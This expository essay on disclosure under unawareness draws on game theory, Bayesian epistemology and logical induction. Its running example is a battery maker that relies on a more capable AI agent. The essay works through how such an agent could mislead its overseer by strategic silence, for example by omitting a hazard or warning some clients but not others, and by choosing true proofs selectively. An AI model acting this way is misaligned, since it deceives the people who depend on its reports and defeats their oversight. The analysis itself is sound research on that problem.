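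*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several, some richer than others. Schipper illustrates the approach with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce their value by $20 but has never thought of a certain innovation. A potential buyer knows that the innovation might add $20 but has never thought of the lawsuit. An economist modelling the two uses states that cover both possibilities, while the owner's states cover only the lawsuit and the buyer's only the innovation. The owner also knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation. Because the owner has never thought of the innovation, the owner pictures a buyer who thinks about neither.

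Game theorists do the same with game trees, which are diagrams of every sequence of moves the players could make. They draw the full tree and smaller trees that leave out some branches. At a given point in the full tree, a player may be reasoning with one of the smaller trees. Another player's move, such as showing a document, can lead the first player to reason with a larger tree.

Unraveling depends on which game tree the receiver has in mind. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, use the example of restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F. A diner who knows about the grades assumes the worst of a restaurant that doesn't display one, but a diner who has never heard of them can't conclude anything from a missing grade. Even a restaurant with a B may prefer not to display it if its owner expects such diners to think B means "fail" in a pass-or-fail system.

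### Four kinds of merchandise

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper announced the central result in their 2011 working paper and presented it in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (2021). A seller's merchandise varies in two respects. It is either low or high quality (L or H), which the buyer knows to ask about. It also either has or lacks a second feature (* or 0), which the buyer may never have thought of. The seller knows both facts and can prove either one, both or neither. The 2021 paper specifies only the order of the buyer's preferences, but suppose for illustration that a buyer who knew both facts would buy 10 units of L*, 20 of L0, 30 of H0 and 40 of H*. The second feature thus makes low-quality merchandise worse and high-quality merchandise better.

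In the first case, the buyer is aware of both features and unraveling is complete. A seller with H* proves both facts and sells 40 units. If a seller proves only H, the buyer concludes that the merchandise is H0, because a seller with H* would have proved the * too, and buys 30. If a seller proves only L, the buyer concludes that the merchandise is L*, because a seller with L0 would have proved the 0 to sell 20 units, and buys 10.

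Now suppose that the buyer has never thought of the second feature, and the seller knows this. The buyer treats merchandise proved to be L as L0, and merchandise proved to be H as H0. The buyer is still skeptical about quality and assumes that a seller who proves nothing has L. The table shows what each seller can sell.

| Merchandise | Sales if the seller never mentions the second feature | Sales if the seller proves everything | Seller's best choice |
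|---|---|---|---|
| L* | 20 | 10 | Say nothing about it |
| L0 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| H0 | 30 | 30 | Either |
| H* | 30 | 40 | Prove it |

The seller with H* gains 10 units by telling the buyer about the second feature, while the seller with L* would lose 10 and so stays silent. The buyer then purchases twice as much as a fully informed buyer would, despite reasoning correctly about everything they are aware of.

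The seller with L* would lose those 10 units by making even a vague reference to the second feature. A certificate that read only "the second feature is either 0 or *" would contain no information about the merchandise, but it would make the buyer aware of the second feature, and the buyer would wonder why the seller hadn't proved that it was 0.

The result depends on the buyer's default assumption, which here is that the merchandise is the 0 kind. If past purchases of L had often turned out to be L*, the buyer might have noticed that L merchandise tends to disappoint and, without knowing why, bought fewer than 20 units. Experience can correct an estimate for an unidentified cause, but only when the new merchandise resembles the old.

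### The coating again

Suppose the battery maker knows to ask whether a coating is long-lived (H) or short-lived (L), but has never thought of the reaction with the additive (*). To match the example exactly, the reaction would have to improve a long-lived coating, perhaps by sealing its pores, and eat through a short-lived one. The agent would then report the reaction when it helps and leave it out when it hurts. When the agent left it out, the battery maker would order 20 units of the coating when it should have ordered 10.

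A hazard that does only harm is worse for the firm. Suppose the reaction damages both kinds of coating, so that a fully informed firm would order 25 units of H* instead of 40, and the other figures stay the same. No agent now gains by mentioning the reaction, so the firm gets no warning. By staying silent, an agent with H* sells 30 units instead of 25, and an agent with L* sells 20 instead of 10. Agents with safe coatings have no reason to prove it, because the firm already assumes their coatings are safe. If the firm were aware of the hazard, these agents would prove their coatings safe, and the firm would infer that the silent agents' coatings were not. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) examines cases in which an informed party does gain by raising a new possibility. The slow reaction isn't such a case as long as it does only harm.

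The firm's cycling tests wouldn't protect it either, because they would confirm everything the agent had shown but wouldn't detect a reaction that takes several years.

### Reasoning without a settled convention

Most disclosure models assume that, in equilibrium, each player correctly expects what the others will do, usually because people have learned what to expect from earlier rounds of the same game. Heifetz and colleagues argue that this justification makes little sense when awareness changes during play. A buyer who discovers the second feature halfway through the sale can't have learned from experience how sellers treat it. The discovery also changes the game the buyer is playing, so the behaviour can't be a steady state.

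They use *prudent rationalizability* instead, which asks what players would do if they reasoned carefully about one another's motives with no shared history. It works by elimination:

1. Start with every strategy available to each player.
2. Discard any strategy that isn't sensible, at each point where the player might have to act, under some cautious belief about the other players. A cautious belief gives at least a small probability to every strategy the others still have that fits what the player has seen.
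3. Repeat with the strategies that remain, until there is nothing left to discard.

With a fully aware buyer, the first round establishes that a buyer shown proof of H* buys 40 units. A buyer shown only proof of H might reasonably buy anything from 30 to 40, depending on what the buyer believes about sellers who stop there. In the second round, the seller with H* proves both facts, because the buyer could buy fewer than 40 if the proof is incomplete. In the third, the buyer realizes this and takes proof of H alone to mean H0. The reasoning continues down to L*, as it did with the 800-, 500- and 200-cycle coatings.

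Caution is essential to this argument. Without it, the seller with H* could be certain that the buyer would respond to a vague claim by ordering 40 units, and the buyer could be certain that only sellers with H* make vague claims. Neither belief is irrational in itself, so nothing would force the seller to prove anything.

Prudent rationalizability has some weaknesses. Heifetz and colleagues describe a game in which one player makes a move that no cautious player would make, and the other must decide whether the first was careless about risk or expected a foolish reply. The concept selects the second explanation, though they accept that both are reasonable. Their working paper also contained a proof that cautious reasoning leads only to outcomes that the version without caution also allows. By 2021 they had withdrawn the proof and called the claim a conjecture. Schipper reports in *Conditional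 Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (2011, revised April 2026) that it is false. The disclosure example doesn't rely on that claim, since its outcome follows from working through the rounds directly.

### Evidence from people and markets

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, ran this kind of game in a laboratory. In one treatment the buyers knew about both features of the good, and in the other they were unaware of the second. As the theory predicts, unraveling occurred in the first treatment but not in the second. On closer analysis, they found that unraveling failed because buyers became confused when sellers naively brought up the second feature. The experiment supports the prediction that unawareness stops unraveling, but it gives much weaker support to the explanation in the table, in which sellers with bad news deliberately keep quiet.

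Real markets usually contain both aware and unaware buyers. In *Worried about adverse product effects?*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2010) use a model of a monopolist to distinguish consumers who are unsure about a harmful side effect from those who have never thought of it. In a later version, they find that the firm is less likely to disclose when more of its customers are unaware, because it doesn't want the information to reach them. The firm discloses more when it can target its messages more precisely, because it can then inform aware customers without alerting the rest. They suggest a regulator might make disclosure mandatory. An AI agent that writes a separate report for each client can target its messages very precisely, so it may discuss a hazard with one battery maker and never mention it to another.

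### Is this just a probability of zero?

In Dye's model, a firm that sets *q* to zero believes that the agent never has a test to hide, so it draws no conclusion from silence, much like a firm that has never thought of the test. This similarity might make a new theory seem unnecessary.

The two firms don't place the same order, however. If L0 and L* are equally common among the four kinds of merchandise, a buyer who knows about the second feature but is sure that the seller has no evidence about it will allow for the risk of L* and buy perhaps 15 units. The unaware buyer will buy 20. Setting *q* to zero removes the aware buyer's suspicion that the seller is hiding something, but that buyer still worries about the feature itself.

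To produce an order for 20, the buyer would also have to give the feature itself a probability of zero. Many economists have taken unawareness to be exactly that. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who called it "folk wisdom" in the field that unawareness is often just zero probability under another name. He answers with three contracts for the sale of a firm that might face a lawsuit:

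- Under the first, the buyer bears the cost of any lawsuit.
- Under the second, the seller bears it.
- Under the third, the seller bears it, but the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first and second contracts but will refuse the third, because its extra payment would be a sure loss. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits and overlooks the clause is indifferent among all three. No assignment of probabilities can explain this, because a lawsuit and the absence of one can't both have probability zero, as this indifference would require.

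This test is hard to use in practice. If reading the third contract makes the buyer think of lawsuits, the unawareness disappears before anyone can observe it, and Schipper acknowledges that choices then reveal very little. He also shows that an economist can always predict an unaware person's choices correctly by assigning zero probability to some events, but those probabilities don't describe anything the person believes.

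For the battery maker, the most important difference is how it might discover the mistake. Suppose it had set *q* for fire tests at 0.01 when the true figure was 0.99. It would value silence at 0.499, almost exactly the average, so agents with above-average results would still show them. The firm would expect to see a fire test in about one of every 200 recommendations but would see one in about half, and it would soon raise *q*. With the slow reaction, the firm already assumes the best, so no agent has a better result to show and the firm sees no surprising evidence.

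Even if the firm did hear of the reaction, it couldn't update its probabilities in the usual way. Halpern and Piermont note that ordinary updating works when a person learns whether a possibility they had already considered is true or false. Here the firm learns of a new possibility, and has to decide how likely it was all along and whether its existence changes the firm's other beliefs. The firm would also see a meaning in the agent's earlier silences that it couldn't have seen before.

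The standard remedy for an overconfident belief is to give every possibility at least a small probability. Prudent rationalizability already requires the buyer to do this, but only for the possibilities in the game the buyer has in mind. The buyer who orders 20 units of L* has met that requirement.

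## Whether general suspicion can replace a list of possible facts

Even if the battery maker has never thought of the slow reaction, it knows that an agent far better at chemistry than its own engineers has probably thought of things they haven't, and that the agent wants its recommendation accepted. The firm can therefore trust every favourable report a little less, to allow for whatever is missing. It would then order fewer than 20 units of L* without having heard of the second feature.

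People often know that there are possibilities they have not conceived of, even though they cannot name them. This is called *awareness of unawareness*. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) gives the examples of family doctors, who know that specialists are aware of things that could improve a patient's treatment, and investors, who know something similar about fund companies.

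### Knowing that something is missing

The firm can know that it is unaware of something, but not that it is unaware of the slow reaction in particular. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018; first appeared in 2006) presents a logic that can express this difference. Its formulas can include "there is an *x* such that", so it can represent a person who knows that there is an *x* they are unaware of but can't name any particular fact that *x* stands for.

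In that logic, every situation a person considered possible contained the same stock of facts, so they had to be certain either that they were aware of everything or that they weren't. The 2009 version lets the stock vary from one situation to another. A firm that has thought of fifty facts about coatings can then be unsure whether there are more.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, attach a probability to this kind of suspicion. In their example, a patient chooses between two medications, each of which may succeed or fail. They add a third outcome, "none of the above", to cover any unforeseen long-term side effect. Two medications with three outcomes each make nine possible states, and the patient can fully describe only four. The patient can still bet on the other five, because everyone will be able to tell afterwards whether an unforeseen side effect appeared. An observer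 can infer from these bets how likely the patient thinks such a side effect is, and whether the patient finds the unknown frightening or exciting.

Awareness of unawareness can be fairly specific. In *Partial Awareness* (2018), a computer shopper knows that quantum computers have some property the shopper can't identify, but can still draw conclusions about what one would be worth to them. The battery maker might reason that any hazard it has missed probably develops slowly, because it would have caught a fast one in its own tests.

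### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem. Scientists can compare only the theories that someone has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. Kyle Stanford calls the missing theories "unconceived alternatives" and argues from the history of science that there have usually been some. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that they threaten a common form of argument, in which scientists eliminate theories one by one and conclude that the last one left is true. The battery maker argues this way when it sees a good test result for each hazard on its list and concludes that the coating is safe.

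The usual remedy is a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something I have not thought of", which has some probability but no content. Abner Shimony proposed it in 1970 to help scientists keep an open mind, but he advised against giving it a numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016). They argue that scientists judge a theory's initial plausibility by comparing it with other theories, and the catch-all contains no theory to compare.

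Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the idea of a catch-all is coherent. The catch-all is everything except what a person can describe, and it is hard to see how that person could grasp "everything". They concede that this objection may rule out too much, since people have beliefs about many things they can't describe precisely.

### What the battery maker would have to assume

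Suppose the battery maker can make sense of a catch-all. Its reply leaves the first two premises of skeptical inference alone and changes the other four:

- Premise 3: the firm no longer has to list the facts the agent might hold. It only has to accept that there may be some it can't list.
- Premise 4: the firm can say how likely it is that the coating has a hazard it hasn't thought of.
- Premise 5: the firm can say how likely the agent would be to produce a favourable dossier if there were such a hazard.
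- Premise 6: an agent whose coating has no such hazard could show this.

The new premise 3 is much easier to satisfy than the old one. The others are harder than they look, as some numbers show.

Suppose the firm starts with an 80% probability that the coating is safe, 15% that it is unsafe for a reason the firm can name, and 5% for the catch-all, that it is unsafe for some other reason. The firm expects a favourable dossier 90% of the time if the coating is safe and 10% of the time if it has a hazard the firm can name. Write *x* for the chance of a favourable dossier if the catch-all is true. After seeing a favourable dossier, the firm should believe that the coating is safe with probability

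(0.80 × 0.9) / (0.80 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05*x*).

The firm doesn't know *x*, but this hardly matters because the result is always between 92% and 98%. If a more suspicious firm started with 50% for safe, 10% for a hazard it can name and 40% for the catch-all, its result could be anywhere from 52% to 98%.

| Starting probability of the catch-all | Chance the coating is safe if *x* = 0 | If *x* = 0.9 | If *x* = 1 |
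|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| 40% | 98% | 55% | 52% |

If *x* were 0, coatings with unimagined hazards would never have a favourable dossier. But the firm's tests don't detect the slow reaction, so *x* is about 0.9, the same as for a safe coating. The dossier therefore doesn't change the odds that a coating is safe rather than subject to the slow reaction, which stay at 16 to 1 for the first firm and 5 to 4 for the second. More tests of the same kind would only help to rule out hazards the firm can name. Even if they ruled out every one, the first firm would be only 94% sure that the coating was safe, and the second 56%.

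The answer depends mainly on the weight of the catch-all, which the dossier contains no information about. Suppose the firm adopts any coating it considers at least 90% likely to be safe. If *x* is 0.9 and the ratio of safe coatings to nameable hazards stays at 80 to 15, the firm will adopt the coating with a catch-all of 5% and reject it with a catch-all of 8%. The firm can't use the models of how much evidence an agent holds to choose between those figures, because they cover only tests that the firm can list.

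Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces an exchange between the statisticians Dennis Lindley and George Barnard. Lindley was willing to set aside a probability ε for other hypotheses and carry on as before with the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard replied that the results would then depend on ε, and that "ε may be anything up to 1". He also remarked that choosing this letter, which mathematicians usually reserve for tiny quantities, had "an emotional significance". Another speaker, in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard’s 105th Birthday* (2020), thought that anyone who believed in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable could use it as a hypothesis. A firm whose advisor understands far more chemistry than it does can't easily believe that.

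Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both the weight and *x* blank. They can still compare the named hypotheses with each other, because the blanks cancel. For the battery maker, a favourable dossier raises the odds of a safe coating over one with a nameable hazard from about 5:1 to 48:1, whatever the firm assumes about the catch-all. But the firm needs the probability that the coating is safe, which it can't work out from those odds.

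Their main example also shows how people usually discover that a hypothesis is missing. A food inspector tests five dishes for *Salmonella*. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one, and all five test positive. This result favours the careless kitchen by more than three million to one. However, even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 tries, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. A favourable dossier does not surprise the battery maker in this way, so it gives no similar sign that a hypothesis is missing.

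Premise 6 also fails, because no test shows that a coating is free of every hazard the firm hasn't thought of, whereas an agent can answer a specific suspicion about fire with a fire test. Good and bad agents therefore stay equally silent, and the firm's suspicion counts against all of them.

An agent with a good coating could describe the slow reaction and prove that its coating is immune, but this could lower the firm's confidence in the coating. If the firm responds by cutting its catch-all from 5% to 2.5%, its confidence rises from 92% to 95%. If it instead decides that there must be many more such reactions and raises the catch-all to 10%, its confidence falls to 87%. Karni and Vierø allow for both responses in their model. They note that mapping the Earth left fewer regions to explore, whereas discovering atoms and the structure of DNA made people feel more ignorant.

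### Assuming the worst

The firm could avoid choosing a weight by assuming the worst. This works for Grossman's apple buyers because the seller can rule out the worst case by showing some apples. But the worst hazard the battery maker hasn't imagined could be ruinous, and no favourable test rules it out. The firm would therefore reject every coating unless the agent could prove it safe against every kind of hazard.

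Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends a similar policy for ordinary readers. Alexander used to read books of pseudohistory and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. If a false argument would sound as convincing to him as a true one, then sounding convincing is no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he had. The battery maker is in the same position when *x* is 0.9. Alexander can fall back on what most historians think, and the firm on its existing coating, which has been in use for years.

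A receiver whose existing estimates are sound can be cautious in a less drastic way. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) studies a cautious decision maker who doesn't try to guess what an expert might reveal. In its example, the expert is a broker, and an investor chooses among three assets without realizing that their returns depend on the exchange rate. The investor knows each asset's average return and picks the one with the highest, which is 3. An investor who knew about the exchange rate could arrange to hold a different asset for each rate and earn an average of 5. If the broker doesn't mention the exchange rate, the investor earns 2 less on average than they could have, but still gets the 3 they expected.

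Piermont assumes that a revelation never changes the value of options the decision maker already had. He notes that this assumption excludes ideas that overturn what the decision maker understands. The slow reaction is such an idea, because the firm's estimate of the coating is wrong until the firm learns of the reaction.

### Learning from past surprises

The firm could instead estimate the weight from experience. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models people who sample objects one at a time and form beliefs about whether the next will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used a simple rule to estimate this chance: the share of past observations whose kind had appeared only once. If the firm has traced 100 coating failures to their causes, and five of those causes appeared only once, it should expect about 5% of future failures to have a cause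 it has never seen.

Counting past surprises works only if future coatings resemble past ones. An agent whose knowledge is growing will recommend coatings from areas of chemistry where the firm has no experience, and hazards that take years to appear make the problem worse. Suppose that 1% of the coatings the agent recommended in its first year had a hazard unknown to the firm, that this rate doubles every year, and that each hazard takes three years to appear. In the sixth year, the firm can count surprises only from the first three years, so it estimates a rate of 2.3% when the true rate for the sixth year is 32%. The firm might notice the doubling and project it forward, but a few rare failures would be weak evidence of a trend.

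A surprise should also affect how many more the firm expects, and the simplest way of handling a catch-all gets this wrong. The philosopher John Earman described the catch-all as a well from which each new theory draws its initial probability. If the well starts at 5% and each discovery takes half of what is left, only 0.16% remains after five discoveries, so a firm that had just had five bad surprises would be less suspicious than ever. Earman himself objected that later theories would start with less and less probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem because they never assign the catch-all a definite probability.

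### Keeping the old odds

Once the firm does hear of a new hazard, it has to revise its other beliefs. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the old odds. Steele and Stefánsson state it for any two incompatible possibilities, *A* and *B*, that the person had already thought of and considered possible:

*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*),

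where *P* gives the person's probabilities before the discovery and *P*⁺ gives them afterwards. If the firm thought that fire was twice as likely as swelling to be the coating's main problem, it should still think so after hearing of the slow reaction.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and it has no effect until someone mentions the reaction. Even so, it would be useful to know that a discovery doesn't disrupt the firm's other beliefs.

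Steele and Stefánsson argue that learning of a new possibility often changes the relative odds of possibilities you had already considered. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had never occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being good friends, although you had already thought of both. Similarly, if the battery maker considers two coatings equally likely to last longest and then learns of a reaction that attacks only one of them, it should change those odds.

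In another example, someone wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that the difficulty of the language will matter too. They expect the cinema's simple-minded owner to choose a film with easy dialogue, and they associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. The odds have changed even though the person has only divided the old possibilities more finely, without adding a new kind of film.

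A defender of the rule could say that in these cases the person first adds the new possibility, keeping the old odds intact, and then learns something that changes those odds. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing seems to prompt the second step. Others separate the two steps. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) treats a person's beliefs after a discovery as the result of both wider awareness and ordinary updating. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that philosophers need an account of how awareness changes before they can say how probabilities should change in response.

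When an interested advisor raises the new possibility, the advisor's choice to mention it prompts the second step. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply reverse Bayesianism only to the types of advisor that the receiver can't rule out from their incentives. If an agent whose coating reacts badly would never have mentioned the reaction, a firm that hears of it from the agent can conclude that the coating doesn't react badly, whatever the old odds were.

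The discovery may also lead the receiver to abandon its old beliefs. Schipper (2025) considers a person who has several candidate sets of probabilities and uses the one they trust most. If they are even slightly unsure of their choice, becoming aware of something new can lead them to switch to another set and so appear to break the rule. The battery maker might reasonably switch if it found that its agent had been using chemistry its engineers had never heard of.

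### When to ignore the advisor

Suppose a safe coating would earn the firm $1 million and an unsafe one would cost it $9 million. The firm should adopt a coating only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe, so it would reject this one without advice. Suppose also that *x* is 0.9, as with the slow reaction.

If the right weight for the catch-all is 5%, adopting the coating whenever the dossier is favourable earns an average of $180,000 per recommendation, which a firm that ignores the agent gives up. If the right weight is 40%, as the more suspicious firm assumes, the same policy loses an average of $2.88 million per recommendation, so ignoring the agent is much better. A firm that can't decide between the two weights should ignore the agent if it thinks the higher one has more than about a 6% chance of being right. But the firm has no better basis for estimating that chance than it had for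 choosing the weight.

Better tests of the hazards the firm can name may not change the decision. If the catch-all starts out more than a ninth as likely as a safe coating, no favourable dossier of this kind can make the firm 90% sure the coating is safe. How sure the firm needs to be also depends on the stakes. If an unsafe coating would cost only $1 million, the firm would need to be just 50% sure, and a favourable dossier would make it 55% sure even if the catch-all started at 40%.

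Whatever the stakes, the firm should still pay attention to bad news, which it would miss if it ignored everything the agent sent. Suppose it starts with a 5% catch-all and receives an unfavourable dossier, perhaps one with no fire test. The probability that the coating is safe drops from 80% to 36%, and the resulting probability would be almost the same without the catch-all.

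## Facts the receiver can state but cannot work out

Skeptical inference can fail even when the battery maker has thought of every possibility. Suppose the firm and the agent share a computer simulation of the coated cell, and the firm wants to know whether any permitted charging schedule would overheat it. A schedule has 40 steps with ten possible charging rates at each, so there are 10^40 schedules. The engineers could write down any one of them and test it within moments, but a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to test them all. The agent shows the firm fifty safe schedules. It has better ways to search, and it may also have found a schedule that overheats the cell, which would disprove the statement "no permitted schedule overheats this cell".

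This firm is aware of every possibility. An unaware buyer would get a new idea from a certificate that read only "either some schedule overheats the cell or none does", but these engineers would learn nothing from it. Premise 3 holds because every fact the agent might be hiding is on the firm's list, but premise 5 fails. If the agent avoided schedules that resemble the dangerous one, its choice of fifty contains a clue. To interpret that clue, the firm would have to know which fifty the agent would have chosen if no schedule were dangerous, and that may depend on a search the firm can't carry out.

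### Logical omniscience

The firm's doubt about the schedules differs from its doubt about whether the coating burns. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain the difference with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case we have to look at the coin. Or we may know the input but not have had time to work out the output, in which case we only have to think for longer.

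Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty that thinking alone could resolve, because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. It also requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a reasoner must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to the statement about charging schedules, because the simulation already determines whether it is true. A perfect Bayesian would give it a probability of 0 or 1 and wouldn't need the agent. A firm that gives it 70% violates the rules of probability, even though 70% may be a sensible estimate.

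### Misleading a mathematician with true proofs

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* how an advisor can take advantage of a receiver who has these in-between probabilities. He imagines a mathematician who calculates probabilities with a computer program and applies Bayes' rule to each theorem someone proves to them. Whoever chooses the proofs can push the mathematician's belief in an unsettled statement as close to 0 or 1 as they like, and then back again, without lying.

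The trick depends on a fact about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the axioms are consistent, no program can sort statements into two piles so that every provable statement lands in one and every refutable statement in the other. For any program that tries, a logician can construct a statement equivalent to "the program puts this statement in the refutable pile". The program must misplace this statement, because the axioms prove it if the program puts it in the refutable pile and refute it if the program puts it in the other.

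Now take an unsettled statement *A*. There must be some theorem *T* that the mathematician would consider at most 50% likely if *A* were true, since otherwise their own probabilities would sort the provable statements from the refutable ones. The adversary proves "if *A*, then *T*", which is true because *T* is. This rules out the cases in which *A* is true and *T* is false, which made up at least half of *A*'s probability. It doesn't affect the cases in which *A* is false. The odds of *A* therefore fall by at least half:

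*P*(*A* and *T*) / *P*(not *A*) ≤ ½ × *P*(*A*) / *P*(not *A*).

Ten such proofs take *A* from even odds to less than one chance in a thousand. Proving consequences of "not *A*" makes *A* more likely. In a real example from Demski, someone may come to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is split into pieces that form two balls of the same size as the original.

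The mathematician is ignoring the fact that somebody chose the proofs. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of taking this into account. The mathematician imagines that nature draws statements one at a time from a fixed lottery and throws away any that contradict the earlier ones. When someone proves a theorem, the mathematician updates on "this was the next statement drawn". Any statement that is still open could be drawn next, so if its chance in the lottery is 1%, its probability can't drop below 1%, whatever order the proofs arrive in. But as Demski later pointed out, someone who models the advisor as a lottery can't learn any deep pattern in what the advisor shows.

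### Demski's impossibility argument

Could a listener have a richer model of the speaker? The standard answer to the clever arguer is to condition on the speaker's choice to make a claim. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), argues that this can be impossible even when the speaker follows a rule so simple that the listener can predict each claim. He considers a Bayesian listener with four properties:

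- *A rich hypothesis space*: the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
- *Belief in the speaker's honesty*: the listener distinguishes "X" from "the speaker claims X", and is certain of X if the speaker claims it.
- *Minimal consistency*: the listener's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to no more than 1.
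- *Computable beliefs*: a program can calculate the listener's probability for any statement.

Demski concludes that no listener can have all four. He labels this a theorem or conjecture, and supports it with a proof sketch.

Suppose the speaker recites one theorem of Peano arithmetic after another. One of the listener's hypotheses is that the speaker will eventually list every theorem and nothing else. Its predictions keep coming true, so its probability can rise to, say, 60%. The listener must then consider every theorem at least 60% likely to appear on the list. Since the listener trusts the speaker, they must also consider every theorem at least 60% likely to be true, including those the speaker hasn't recited yet. By minimal consistency, they must give every refutable statement a probability of at most 40%. A program that calculated the listener's beliefs could then separate provable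 statements from refutable ones by checking whether each statement's probability was above or below 50%. No program can do that, so the listener's beliefs aren't computable.

The speaker needn't be clever, because a short program can list all the theorems by checking every possible proof in turn. The listener could run the same program to see what comes next, but can't work out whether a given statement will *ever* appear.

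### Is this about selection?

One objection was that the argument isn't about filtered evidence, because the speaker in the proof doesn't hide anything permanently. On this view, the difficulty is in reasoning about everything that an endless process will produce, and it would be the same if nobody were selecting facts. Demski largely accepted this. He had come to the argument through a puzzle about filtered evidence, but he agreed that for research purposes it was better framed as a limit on making Eisenstat's mathematician smarter. He still thought it was a problem for Bayesians, because their framework has no way to represent someone who believes a hypothesis but hasn't yet worked out all its consequences. This is also a problem for premise 5, because a receiver who interprets a silence has to work out what a hypothesis about the advisor implies.

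Perfect honesty may also seem an unrealistic assumption. Demski replies that the listener need only give it some probability, since their beliefs conditional on honesty would then be uncomputable, which he considers about as bad. He adds that the usual models of filtered evidence assume honesty too. Small doubts wouldn't avoid the problem. If the listener considered every claim 99% reliable, the 60% in the proof would become 59.4%, still more than half. The proof wouldn't apply to a listener who looked only a thousand claims ahead, because they could run their model of the speaker that far and stop.

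A defender of Bayesianism could also answer that the theory describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, who has no trouble with uncomputable beliefs. Demski replies that Bayesians give advice to doctors, statisticians and programmers, who need to know how to improve their beliefs with the thinking time they have, and that describing the ideal doesn't tell them how.

It is also hard to know when one is close to the ideal. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study probabilities for arithmetical statements, where the probabilities must respect everything the axioms can prove. They find that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right probability, but no one can ever tell how far off the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* takes such limits as a guide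 to what rationality requires, and chooses between rival rules of probability by looking at what a computer can calculate.

### When the possibilities are finite

The battery maker has a finite number of schedules to consider, so it could in principle compute everything it needs. Demski also makes a weaker point that applies to such cases. It is often easy to predict the effects of a known cause but much harder to infer the cause from its effects.

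Suppose 60 yes-or-no facts about the coating determine which reports the agent shows, and the firm knows the agent's rule for choosing reports. The firm can take any combination of facts, apply the rule, and see which reports would result. But to interpret the reports it received, it has to find all the combinations that would have led to them, and there may be no better method than trying every possible combination. At a billion combinations a second, that would take 37 years. With 100 facts, it would take 40 trillion. Many rules allow shortcuts, but most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for every rule. Whether such a method exists is closely related to the unsolved question of whether P equals NP. Every premise except the fifth could hold for this firm.

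*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a 2023 reply to Demski, gives an everyday example. A reader follows two camps of news sources, each of which includes some reliable sources that report selected facts. Someone who believes one camp will find most of its sources credible and most of the other camp's not. A single report could therefore flip the reader's whole outlook, and working out which report should do so may be intractable. The essay relies on proofs that, in the hardest cases, even approximately updating a network of connected beliefs is intractable. But it never defines the reader's network mathematically, as one commenter complained, so it doesn't establish that this network is one of the hard cases. The discussion also mentions, however, that good approximations are feasible when none of the beliefs is too close to certainty.

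### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose *logical induction* as a way to assign sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or refuted. They treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover slowly releases new results while traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a program that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard.

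Nobody can push a logical inductor's beliefs up and down forever. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying at the low price and selling at the high one, so the price must eventually settle. A logical inductor also avoids Demski's dilemma because it relies on traders, which can be less complete than the hypotheses of a Bayesian who must include all the logical consequences of each one. A trader can act on a single pattern, such as that a statement and its negation shouldn't both have high prices, and ignore everything else.

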